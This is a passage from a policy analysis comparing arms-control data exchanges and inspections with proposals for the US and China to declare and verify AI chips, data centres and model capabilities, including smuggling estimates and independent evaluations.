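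Russian officials now make a similar argument. In August 2022, Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu said that without trust, verification becomes "a source of intelligence information" (quoted in Rosa Hernández, *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange*, 2023). When Putin suspended New START the following February, he called it nonsense to admit American inspectors while Washington was helping Ukraine attack Russian aviation (Meduza, *Mr. Putin, the mic is yours*, 2023). A Russian delegate, Kravchenko, claimed that Russia's opponents had repeatedly passed information to a "third party" that used it for strikes (*Implementation of OSCE politico-military commitments*, 2025).

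The danger is real in wartime, but it can't explain everything Russia withheld. Russia also failed to return a questionnaire on a military code of conduct, and the answers would be of little use for targeting missiles. In its letter of January 2023, Russia gave a different main reason, that Czechia and Ukraine had stopped sending it their data.

Iran's experience is also mixed. In 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that were subject to IAEA inspection. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency and demanded guarantees for its facilities and scientists. RUSI warns that other states may conclude that openness helps their enemies choose targets. But Israel cited its own intelligence as the reason for attacking, and Iran had already been limiting inspectors' access for years. Iran has also restricted inspections as a bargaining tactic, according to PBS's *Iran's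 president suspends cooperation with UN nuclear watchdog*.

An outside body could in theory inspect everything and report only whether a state was complying. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that both sides would have to trust it to keep the rest secret, and the CIA's use of the UN teams in Iraq makes that trust harder. Their theory is about limits on weapons. The Vienna Document and the UN Register set no such limits, so only its account of what disclosure reveals applies to them.

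### Whether good relations came first

Another explanation is that governments on good terms share data and believe it, so the treaty's rules deserve little of the credit. *CFE Will It Remain a Cornerstone of European Security* (Andres 2007), an account by one of the treaty's negotiators, gives part of the credit to two decades of détente. When the Soviet delegation handed over its first data in 1990, the Western side hoped it had simply left out a book. The NATO allies met quickly, then initialled the treaty anyway because nobody wanted to spoil the next day's summit in Paris.

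The timing of later events supports this explanation. The CFE Treaty survived its worst dispute over figures in 1990–91, when relations were improving. In 1995 Russia broke its flank limits, and NATO, which wanted Russian help in Bosnia, offered to relax them. Russia suspended the treaty in 2007 without any comparable dispute over data. China left the UN Register in 1998 over the status of Taiwan, not over a challenge to its numbers. Coe and Vaynman note that political change in Germany and Japan ended the interwar naval treaties, which had never depended on inspectors. Their theory better explains why states fail to make agreements than why they abandon them.

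The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) is more pessimistic. It doubts that hostile governments will limit weapons they consider critical, and accuses Washington of overlooking violations to protect the arms control process. The flank compromise fits that accusation. The doubt about critical weapons is harder to reconcile with the tens of thousands of weapons that states gave up under the CFE Treaty, unless Moscow no longer considered them critical.

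But bad relations did not end the data exchanges immediately. Russia was still supplying Vienna Document figures after its 2008 war with Georgia, and it still accepted some visits after it annexed Crimea in 2014. Its last New START totals were for September 2022, seven months into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. After Russia suspended the CFE Treaty, NATO (2007) announced that its members had chosen "not to respond in kind", and they sent Russia their data for almost four more years. They evidently saw little danger in this. Disclosing a list of regiments and their bases is much more dangerous once an enemy is firing missiles at them, so politics also affects how severe Coe and Vaynman's trade-off is.

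States may not need to trust each other to reach an arms control agreement. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 such agreements since 1713 and argues that they become more likely when political upheaval makes a rival harder to predict. A government that was sure its rival would cheat now sees some chance that it won't, and takes the risk if it can inspect closely. Three months before the United States and the Soviet Union signed the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American officials were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. The CFE Treaty fits both Vaynman's theory and the theory that good relations lead to agreements, because Mikhail Gorbachev made the Soviet Union both friendlier and less predictable.

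Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that at least some willingness to make a deal has to come before the details of verification. In August 2026, six months after New START expired, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* reported that Russia and the United States were not discussing a replacement.

The Vienna Document now works best among states with the least reason to fear each other. By February 2023, 50 of the 57 states had sent their yearly data and four more had sent theirs late, according to Rosa Hernández. Russia had sent none. Armenia and Azerbaijan, which have fought each other repeatedly, apply the document only to a limited extent, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025).

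Good relations can help countries keep exchanging data, but they don't make the data accurate. South Korea and the United States are close allies with no obvious reason to deceive each other, yet their missile entries in the UN Register for 1998 differed widely.

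## Proposals to declare and inspect AI computing power and models

Several researchers have drawn on arms control to design ways for rival states to check one another's AI development. Most of their proposals are meant to verify limits, so they would require states to reveal far more than a public indicator would need. The American and Chinese governments are discussing much less disclosure. By December 2026 they had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and American officials expected to compare methods of testing models, but neither government had publicly offered figures for its chips, training runs or model capabilities.

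### From nuclear plants to data centres

Baker's 2023 study is an early attempt to apply the record of nuclear verification to AI. It covers only the training of models on very large numbers of specialised chips, and leaves open what the rules should be. One possible rule would require a developer to stop training a model once its skill at cyberattack reaches an agreed level on an objective test.

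States would declare their data centres and the advanced chips in them. Inspectors would check that the chips were there. They would also check that nobody had tampered with the chips, which would contain mechanisms for checking compliance. Nuclear treaties offer two precedents for who would receive the declarations. Most states report their nuclear material to international inspectors, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union reported their missiles to each other.

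The main danger would be an undeclared data centre. Early nuclear inspections concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones. After Iraq nearly built a nuclear weapon despite these inspections, governments greatly strengthened the system. Inspectors of AI would therefore also have to look for chips that a state had diverted to undeclared sites.

Baker takes the likely objections one at a time and finds a nuclear precedent for each:

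- Governments may not want to reveal where their data centres are, but nearly all states disclose their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where they kept nuclear weapons.
- Inspections cost money and interrupt work, but by a rough calculation they would cost no more than nuclear inspections do.
- No international body has authority to inspect AI, but nuclear inspectors began with research reactors and only later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities.

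Baker calls a problem "manageable" if it was at least as hard in some nuclear verification system that states adopted and that worked. But different systems solved different problems, so this doesn't show that one AI agreement could solve them all at once. Baker also concedes that governments would probably be less willing to accept costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they gave AI security a fairly low priority in 2023.

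The strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures at detecting violations, though nobody can count the violations that inspectors missed. Detection also does not guarantee that a treaty survives. The United States left the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

AI also has no equivalent of the 300-station network that monitors for nuclear tests. Distant instruments can detect the waves from an underground explosion, but a forbidden training run may look much like permitted work from outside the data centre.

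### Six ways to check what chips are doing

Baker later worked out the checks in more detail with four other researchers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. The parties would declare which models, data and code they had used, preferably through technology that lets a rival confirm the claim without seeing the secrets behind it. The rival would then need to establish that:

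- the declared work really produced the declared model and its outputs
- the model has the properties that the rules require, such as a test score below some limit
- the declared work accounts for all the computing in known data centres
- nobody is using a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips.

They propose six layers of verification:

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
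|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep traces of their activity for confidential analysis | States may not trust the supplier; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Meters record power use, and secure computers repeat parts of the declared work | Technical problems remain unsolved |
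| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially | A secret project may employ only loyal people |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Third parties can't easily check the evidence |

Baker and colleagues describe the six layers as largely independent, so several weak checks could add up to a strong one. If each layer had a 30 percent chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88 percent. The figure would be lower if layers shared a weakness. For example, a government that limited a secret project to a few loyal people would defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

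States could set up the three layers that rely on people with relatively little preparation. If each layer independently caught 30 percent of violations, together they would catch about 66 percent. Violators could probably get around the other three layers until engineers make substantial progress.

Baker and colleagues suggest that if a state refuses to cooperate, others could presume it has broken the rules, as in nuclear non-proliferation. This presumption can be wrong. Iraq kept obstructing inspectors after it had suspended its banned weapons programmes. Their other suggestion, that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation, is safer because nobody would have to guess what the state was hiding.

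Verifying that a state followed a rule also does not show that the rule was useful. Inspectors might establish that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train, but Baker and colleagues acknowledge that others would have to determine whether such a model was safe.

### A ban with two thresholds

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft an agreement that would stop states from developing AI much smarter than humans until they could do so safely, possibly for decades. The institute has long warned that such AI could cause human extinction.

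The draft would prohibit training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ would require approval and monitoring, and smaller projects would need neither. People could continue to use existing models. These limits are very low. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit and training Grok 3 took about 350 times.

An executive council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members, and a technical body would coordinate the checks. Governments would make owners report their chips. Intelligence agencies and police would search for unreported chips using supply records, electricity use, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which the CFE Treaty also allowed. New chips would be easier to track because only a few companies make them. The United States and China could also verify compliance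 independently, much as they use national technical means to monitor nuclear weapons.

Low thresholds make the accounting difficult. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps half of that. At that rate, 1,000 H100s would reach the upper limit in 23 days. Baker and colleagues designed their layers to oversee larger projects than this. A data centre with 10,000 H100s would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, so an error of 8 percent in its accounts could hide a banned training run. Inspectors would need other evidence to find the run, such as a record of the code the chips ran.

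A fixed threshold also gets weaker over time, because developers learn to train better models with the same computing power. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that brings superintelligence closer. That ban is much harder to turn into a counting rule, because inspectors could disagree about whether an experiment is dangerous.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement, that it would give up America's lead, and that inspections could leak secrets. They still prefer it to a pause by the United States alone, which they estimate would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Their case for including China therefore depends partly on their estimate of how many months Chinese companies are behind.

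### Data that would only inform

All three proposals would collect data to verify limits, whereas the Global AI Observatory would only provide information. Geoff Mulgan, Thomas Malone and colleagues proposed it through the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs in 2023, and modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. The observatory would collect reports of AI incidents in a standard form, keep a register of important AI systems, and publish figures on matters such as spending and use.

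| Proposal | What it would collect | Who would receive it | Purpose | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | Locations of data centres and chips | Inspectors | Verify limits | Nuclear treaties |
| Baker and colleagues | Models, data and code behind large projects | Other parties, with secrets protected | Verify limits | Arms control generally |
| Scher and colleagues | Chips and larger training runs | A technical body under a US–China council | Verify a ban | Several existing treaties |
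| Global AI Observatory | Incidents, important systems, spending and use | Governments and the public | Inform | The climate panel |

Data used only to inform can be less exact than data used to enforce a ban. The 8 percent error that could hide a banned training run would barely affect a comparison between countries. If one country had five times as much computing power as another, an 8 percent error in the larger total would put the ratio between 4.6 and 5.4, which wouldn't change which country was ahead.

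A limit also encourages a state to report less than it has. Without one, a government might exaggerate its computing power to impress investors or understate it to avoid tighter export controls, so readers could not assume that errors always ran in the same direction.

### The incident channel and the Shenzhen meeting

The United States and China held official talks on AI risks in May 2024, and later that year agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. They did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. At a summit in China in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. China's announcement did not describe the talks' scope.

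China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi visited Washington later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (2026).

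The two announcements used different names for the subject. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) called it artificial intelligence and said the dialogue's purpose was to "exchange views". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described the Chinese government's one-page statement on the whole summit as light on details.

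The channel somewhat resembles the Vienna Document's notices of military exercises, but those notices have agreed thresholds. Berkowitz found it unclear which AI incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Unless the governments agree on this, each can decide that an embarrassing incident is not serious enough to report, much as Russia declared its troop movements routine in February 2022.

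On 10 November, Bessent said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest either government has come in public to discussing how to measure AI capability. But the two countries could compare methods without sharing scores, and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

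Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence about AI, in which Xi called for better communication to guard against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The next day, Bessent described a firmer result, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work.

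Neither government appears to have published results from a separate November session of the dialogue, and no public account of the talks mentions an exchange of capability data. They could be discussing one privately, but the dispute over chips makes this less likely. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that AI chips and export controls remained in dispute after the summit. Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese customers rent remotely. If China declared where its computing power came from, it could help American officials identify what to restrict next.

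Bessent also said that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it can buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own. As China makes more of its own chips, American sales records will reveal less about how much computing power it has. Washington would then have more reason to want China to declare its computing power, though the declaration would be harder to check.

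### What each side would exchange

People who treat Cold War arms control as a model argue that rivals have already shared secrets more dangerous than the location of a data centre. Baker and colleagues add that a severe shock can make governments cooperate quickly, and cite the responses to the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001. They want researchers to develop the tools beforehand, so that governments can use them once they are willing to cooperate. This is a good reason to do the research, but a weaker reason to expect an agreement soon.

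Baker and colleagues also say that if the United States could verify how Chinese customers used American chips, it could prevent military use without banning sales to a whole country, which might interest Beijing. They believe American companies might also earn more. The November restrictions took the opposite approach.

Both governments face pressure to compete. Senior American legislators from both parties have opposed AI safety proposals, some arguing that strict rules would help China. Baker and colleagues report that the Chinese government has also retreated from stricter safety proposals, amid arguments there that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. Each government could be more confident about restraint if it could see what the other was doing, but neither has an obvious reason to be the first to open its data centres to inspection.

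Some writers at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, would prefer technical exchange to negotiation. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covers a discussion the institution hosted in October on how to make the dialogue practical. Technical exchange is easier because engineers can compare ways of testing a model without either government accepting a limit or revealing its best model's results. But the two countries could develop excellent common testing methods and still have no common figures.

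Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has taken a similar position in China. She considers a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and recommends narrow exchanges on terminology, incidents and AI safety evaluation, along with joint exercises to rehearse AI emergencies. She also warns that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. A quick message from the other government might prevent that mistake, but a count of its chips would do little to help.

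Cai Cuihong of Fudan University sets stricter conditions. She supports reciprocal exchanges on incidents, methods of evaluating models, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. But she writes that China would not accept "being folded passively into" frameworks that the United States alone defined. China would find CAISI's partly private tests of DeepSeek hard to accept on those terms.

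Cai would also confine cooperation to high-risk matters such as cyberattacks, loss of control over autonomous systems, and nuclear command. She objects to using security as a general reason to control civilian AI, cloud services, open-source models or scientific exchange. Her objection would probably cover a chip declaration detailed enough to verify a limit, since companies run civilian cloud services on the same kinds of chips they use to train frontier models. She also insists that countries of the Global South take part in AI governance, which would be hard to reconcile with the two-member council that Scher and colleagues would start with.

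Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, proposes expanding the existing agreement about nuclear weapons to include more nuclear powers and more detailed ways to assess risk. This would commit China to discussing how it uses AI in nuclear command, but not to publishing how much AI it has.

These scholars do not speak for the Chinese government, though they help shape the debate in China. Their proposals overlap with Bessent's on two subjects, incident reports and testing methods. None includes a regular exchange of figures on chips or capability.

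Chinese experts are still willing to use some outside evidence. In May the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, cited the International AI Safety Report to show that AI was advancing rapidly. The Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio leads that report, and scientists from many countries contribute to it. The institute also used an American model, Anthropic's Mythos, as an example of AI's risks.

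## Which features could carry over to frontier AI

Neither the American nor the Chinese government publishes a list of its country's AI data centres, so Epoch AI has started one from outside. Its entries look a little like those for tank regiments under the CFE Treaty. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 170 megawatts of power for its equipment and the computing power of 81,000 H100 chips. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

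An official register could use similar entries, with the owner supplying the numbers. This one is invented:

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Site | Northfield 1, State A |
| Owner | Example Cloud |
| Main user | Example Lab, which rents 70 percent of the site |
| Chips installed and running on 1 January | 40,000 Nvidia B200 and 20,000 Nvidia H100 |
| Power for computing equipment | 100 megawatts |
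| Change since the last report | 15,000 B200 added |

Readers can use the power figure to roughly check the chip count. Here, dividing power by chips gives 1.7 kilowatts per chip. If the owner had reported only half the chips, the result would be 3.3 kilowatts per chip, and readers could ask what else was using the electricity.

### Counting rules

Even this short entry depends on definitions. The words "installed and running" exclude chips sitting in a warehouse. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to mainland China, though Beijing had not approved imports on that scale. Those chips would count toward China's total under a rule based on territory, but toward no country's total under a rule based on use.

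Chip ownership is also a poor guide to who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) points out that most frontier developers do not own the chips they work with. If a Chinese developer rents chips in Malaysia from a Singaporean company, Malaysia could report them by location, Singapore by ownership and China by use. All three reports could be honest, but adding them together would count the same chips three times.

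A register also needs a minimum size for the sites it lists. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that more than 60 very large data centres were running or under construction in July 2026, three of them in China. Once finished, they would together have about 27 percent as much computing power as all the AI chips deployed at that time. A register limited to such sites would miss almost three-quarters of the deployed computing power, and probably more, because some of the sites were unfinished.

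Classifying and counting AI chips is no harder than what the CFE negotiators managed with conventional weapons. A chip has a maker, a model name and a published specification, so it is easier to classify than a troop carrier that can also tow a gun. Counting rules carry over, as long as each entry lists the chips' location, owner and user separately.

### A common unit

To add up unlike chips, analysts multiply the number of each type by its performance relative to an H100:

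H100-equivalents = Σ *nᵢ* × *pᵢ*

where *nᵢ* is the number of chips of type *i* and *pᵢ* is the weight for that type. Epoch AI bases its weights on how many 8-bit operations, a fast and imprecise kind of arithmetic, a chip can perform each second. Its published figures imply a weight of about 2.5 for Nvidia's B200 and 0.5 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT. The invented site therefore has 40,000 × 2.5 + 20,000 × 1, or 120,000 H100-equivalents.

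Now suppose that this is State A's only site, and that State B has 220,000 Ascend 950DTs and nothing else. The ranking depends on the weight for the Huawei chip:

| Weight of an Ascend 950DT | State A's total | State B's total | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 120,000 | 88,000 | 1.36 |
| 0.5 | 120,000 | 110,000 | 1.09 |
| 0.6 | 120,000 | 132,000 | 0.91 |

Raising one weight from 0.5 to 0.6 puts State B ahead, although neither country has gained any chips. People can reasonably disagree about such weights. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) warns that the rated speeds it uses to compare Huawei and Nvidia chips may not reflect performance in practice.

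The right measure of computing capacity also depends on the kind of work. Running a trained model for users (inference) depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, used an index that accounts for both. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while computing capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew by a factor of only 2.6.

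China's share of AI capacity also differs when it is measured in electricity rather than computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which uses the same database, puts China's share at around 11 percent in gigawatts, probably because China's chips need more electricity for the same amount of computing.

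These disputes would not change who is ahead now. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72 percent of new AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, a ratio of 7.2 to 1. If every chip in China were counted double, the ratio would still be 3.6 to 1.

The common unit needs changes before rivals could share it. SIPRI's critics had to work out its unit values, but a chip register could publish raw chip counts beside the total, with separate weights for training and inference. A government that rejected a weight could then replace it and still use the counts.

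### Reports from sellers and buyers

In a two-sided register, Nvidia would report how many chips it had sold to each customer. The customer would report how many it had bought, resold, scrapped and kept. If the customer started with none, the sums are simple:

chips on hand = chips bought − chips resold − chips scrapped

A similar check has already exposed one large gap. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since its founding in 2023, according to press reports quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). When Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's sites, it found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips. Nobody has proved that the other roughly 50,000 went to China, but investigators knew from the mismatch where to look.

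Customs records can work the same way between countries. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares both countries' records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Differences in how customs offices record a shipment's origin and destination could explain part of the gap, but its direction fits smuggling. American export controls give a trader in Malaysia a reason to disguise the goods, while the importer in China has less to hide because selling restricted chips is legal there.

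Smugglers can use false labels to defeat checks that compare reports from both sides of a deal. In October 2026, Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million worth of servers with AI chips that had been declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). If both sides use the same false label, their reports will agree but both will be wrong.

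Epoch AI's estimate of the total also combines two calculations. One starts with chips missing from legitimate supply chains and gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The other starts with the number of dealers in China and how much they sell, and gives about 700,000. The combined central estimate is 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The agreement between the two calculations is only mildly reassuring, because their ranges are so wide that they were very likely to overlap. The largest unknown is the share of smuggling that investigators have found, which Epoch AI assumes could be anywhere from a tenth to four-fifths.

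Rented computing power is harder still to track, because no chip crosses a border for customs to record. In March 2025, Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. Malaysia's government said it was checking the reports, according to Fortune (2025). The cloud company and its customer could each report such a rental, stating the number of chips and months, but only if the register covered rentals.

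Foreign sellers also cannot report the chips a country makes for itself, just as the UN Register misses tanks from a state's own factories. This gap would be small for now, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It would grow if China replaced imported chips with its own.

Two-sided reporting would have to be extended to cover rentals and domestic sales, and even then it would be better at catching careless companies than determined smugglers.

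### An independent publisher

Epoch AI already does for AI chips roughly what SIPRI does for arms transfers. Its customs-based estimates depend on a convenient fact, that companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, as 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, explains. The Taiwanese report also gives Epoch AI's count of chips, unweighted, which makes China look stronger. The table sets this beside Epoch AI's other figures, including Epoch AI's older series on large clusters of chips:

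| What the figure covers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of known clusters, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |
| Computing power acquired since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| Number of AI chips | – | About 18% |
| Computing power companies owned at the end of 2025 | 71% (five largest owners) | Just over 5% |

China's share ranges from 5 to 18 percent across four figures from the same organisation. The lowest figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

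The figures also imply that, at the end of 2025, the world had roughly 20 million H100-equivalents and China had roughly 1.2 million from legal imports and its own factories. Adding 660,000 for smuggling brings China's total to about 1.9 million, with a range of 1.5 million to 2.8 million from uncertainty about smuggling alone. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned about 14 million, based on Epoch AI's estimate of their share. That is about seven and a half times China's total, with a range of roughly five to nine and a half. Counting the H200s in Hong Kong, which have the same rated speed as H100s, would add almost a third to China's total.

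Other estimates of smuggling are not all independent. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, put the total at 452,000 H100-equivalents by building on earlier work from the Center for a New American Security, parts of which Epoch AI also used. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) states that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That is nearly nine times the power of the Horinger site, but converting it into H100-equivalents would require knowing the mix of chips.

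The American government already uses this outside work. The Federal Reserve (2026) drew on Epoch AI's data on computing clusters and labelled the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because they cover only verified systems. The Chinese government is not known to have relied on Epoch AI. It could object that much of the evidence on smuggling comes from American indictments and newspapers. But because Epoch AI shows its calculation, a Chinese official could reject the 660,000 and still accept the 1.2 million.

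The use of an independent publisher carries over to frontier AI. Such a publisher needs no treaty, and it can publish a range where a government would have to defend a single number.

### An unbroken series

SIPRI's yearly figures suit arms deliveries, which take years to change a country's position, but AI changes faster. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. States can report a January delivery to the UN Register almost 17 months later. At that rate, the computing power sold each quarter would be 3.7 times as large by the time the public saw the figure. If quarterly reports were published a month after each quarter, the oldest deliveries would be four months old and the computing power sold each quarter would have grown by about 36 percent.

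Models change faster than chip stocks do. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro by December, so a yearly table of each country's best model would have left out one of them.

Whoever keeps the series will also have to change the unit as chips change, and should then recalculate the earlier years, as SIPRI does. Recalculating is easy if the raw chip counts are public. The main changes the unbroken series needs are quarterly chip figures and an update to the capability figures whenever an important model appears.

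### Capability that a chip count misses

A chip register would measure an input. Epoch AI finds that most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier developers, so two countries with equal chip stocks could be devoting very different amounts of computing power to frontier AI.

Developers also learn to get more from the same chips. Suppose, for illustration, that they halve the computing needed for a given result each year. After two years, a country with a fixed stock of one million chips could do what used to take four million, but the register would show no change. Better tank armour similarly made it harder to compare armies by counting tanks, but armies had to fit it one vehicle at a time, while a developer can apply a better training method across a whole data centre at once.

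A trained model is easier to transfer than a tank, and its owner keeps a copy. It consists of weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with the file of weights and enough chips can run it. The engineers in Malaysia needed to bring home only the finished models. When a Chinese company publishes its weights, American companies can use the model the same day. Two-sided reporting fails for models because a thief will not report copying one, and there is no buyer to report a free download.

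Lag in months avoids some of these problems by measuring what the models can do, but it depends heavily on the tests used. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used general benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It found that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) had put the lag in cybersecurity at roughly twice that. The figures are seven weeks apart, but they probably differ mainly because they cover different ranges of skills. American officials could quote three months to argue that China is catching up and export controls should be tightened, or seven to argue that the existing controls work.

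Whether developers can see the test questions matters too. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Beijing would have reason to prefer the public tests, and Washington the private ones.

All these figures compare open models with closed ones, not China with the United States. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. A Chinese company could also keep its best model closed.

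Unreleased models are a more serious gap. Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believe the strongest can be released safely, and staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. If the best internal American models were four months ahead of the public ones, Raschka's three-month lag would become seven months, unless Chinese companies were also holding back stronger models.

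The published lag between Chinese and American models could mislead readers if American companies stopped releasing their best models. Chinese models would catch up with the last public American ones, and the published lag would fall to zero even if the real gap were growing. A counting rule therefore carries over easily for released models, but it can't cover national capability unless someone can inspect what the companies haven't released.

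### Inspection

Inspectors would have much to verify about chips. Epoch AI's evidence that a building at Horinger was running included blurred colours over its cooling fans in satellite images and cars parked outside. Epoch AI could not see how full the racks were, so it used a reported occupancy rate of about 76 percent for the area, which gave an estimate of about 81,000 H100-equivalents. If the racks were full, the site would have about 107,000. An inspector could determine the actual occupancy in a visit.

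A defence ministry can order its own regiments to admit inspectors, but most AI chips belong to companies with secrets to protect from competitors as well as from foreign states. Concentrated ownership helps a little, because a law covering a handful of firms would reach most of the world's AI computing power. The five largest American owners held 63 percent of it in early 2024 and 71 percent by the end of 2025. Epoch AI has not yet been able to break down China's share by company, and inspectors there would first need a list of owners.

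Some American policymakers favour location verification, which uses technical methods to establish where a chip is. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) discusses it as a way to enforce export controls. Location verification could replace some visits, but a chip's location does not reveal who is renting it or what they are training. China would also have little reason to accept a tracking system that Washington had designed to stop it from importing chips.

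Inspecting capability is harder, though there is now a working example inside one country. In November 2026, METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which Anthropic gave it access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

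METR's access also led to a finding that Anthropic had not reached by itself, that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. In May, METR (2026) had already concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse. METR's willingness to disagree publicly with Anthropic is some evidence that it is independent.

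Readers still have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. In its earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR noted that the February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, only some of which METR had seen. CFE inspectors also worked in private, but their governments received the findings and could compare them with a declaration, whereas the public has little evidence with which to test METR's conclusion about Anthropic.

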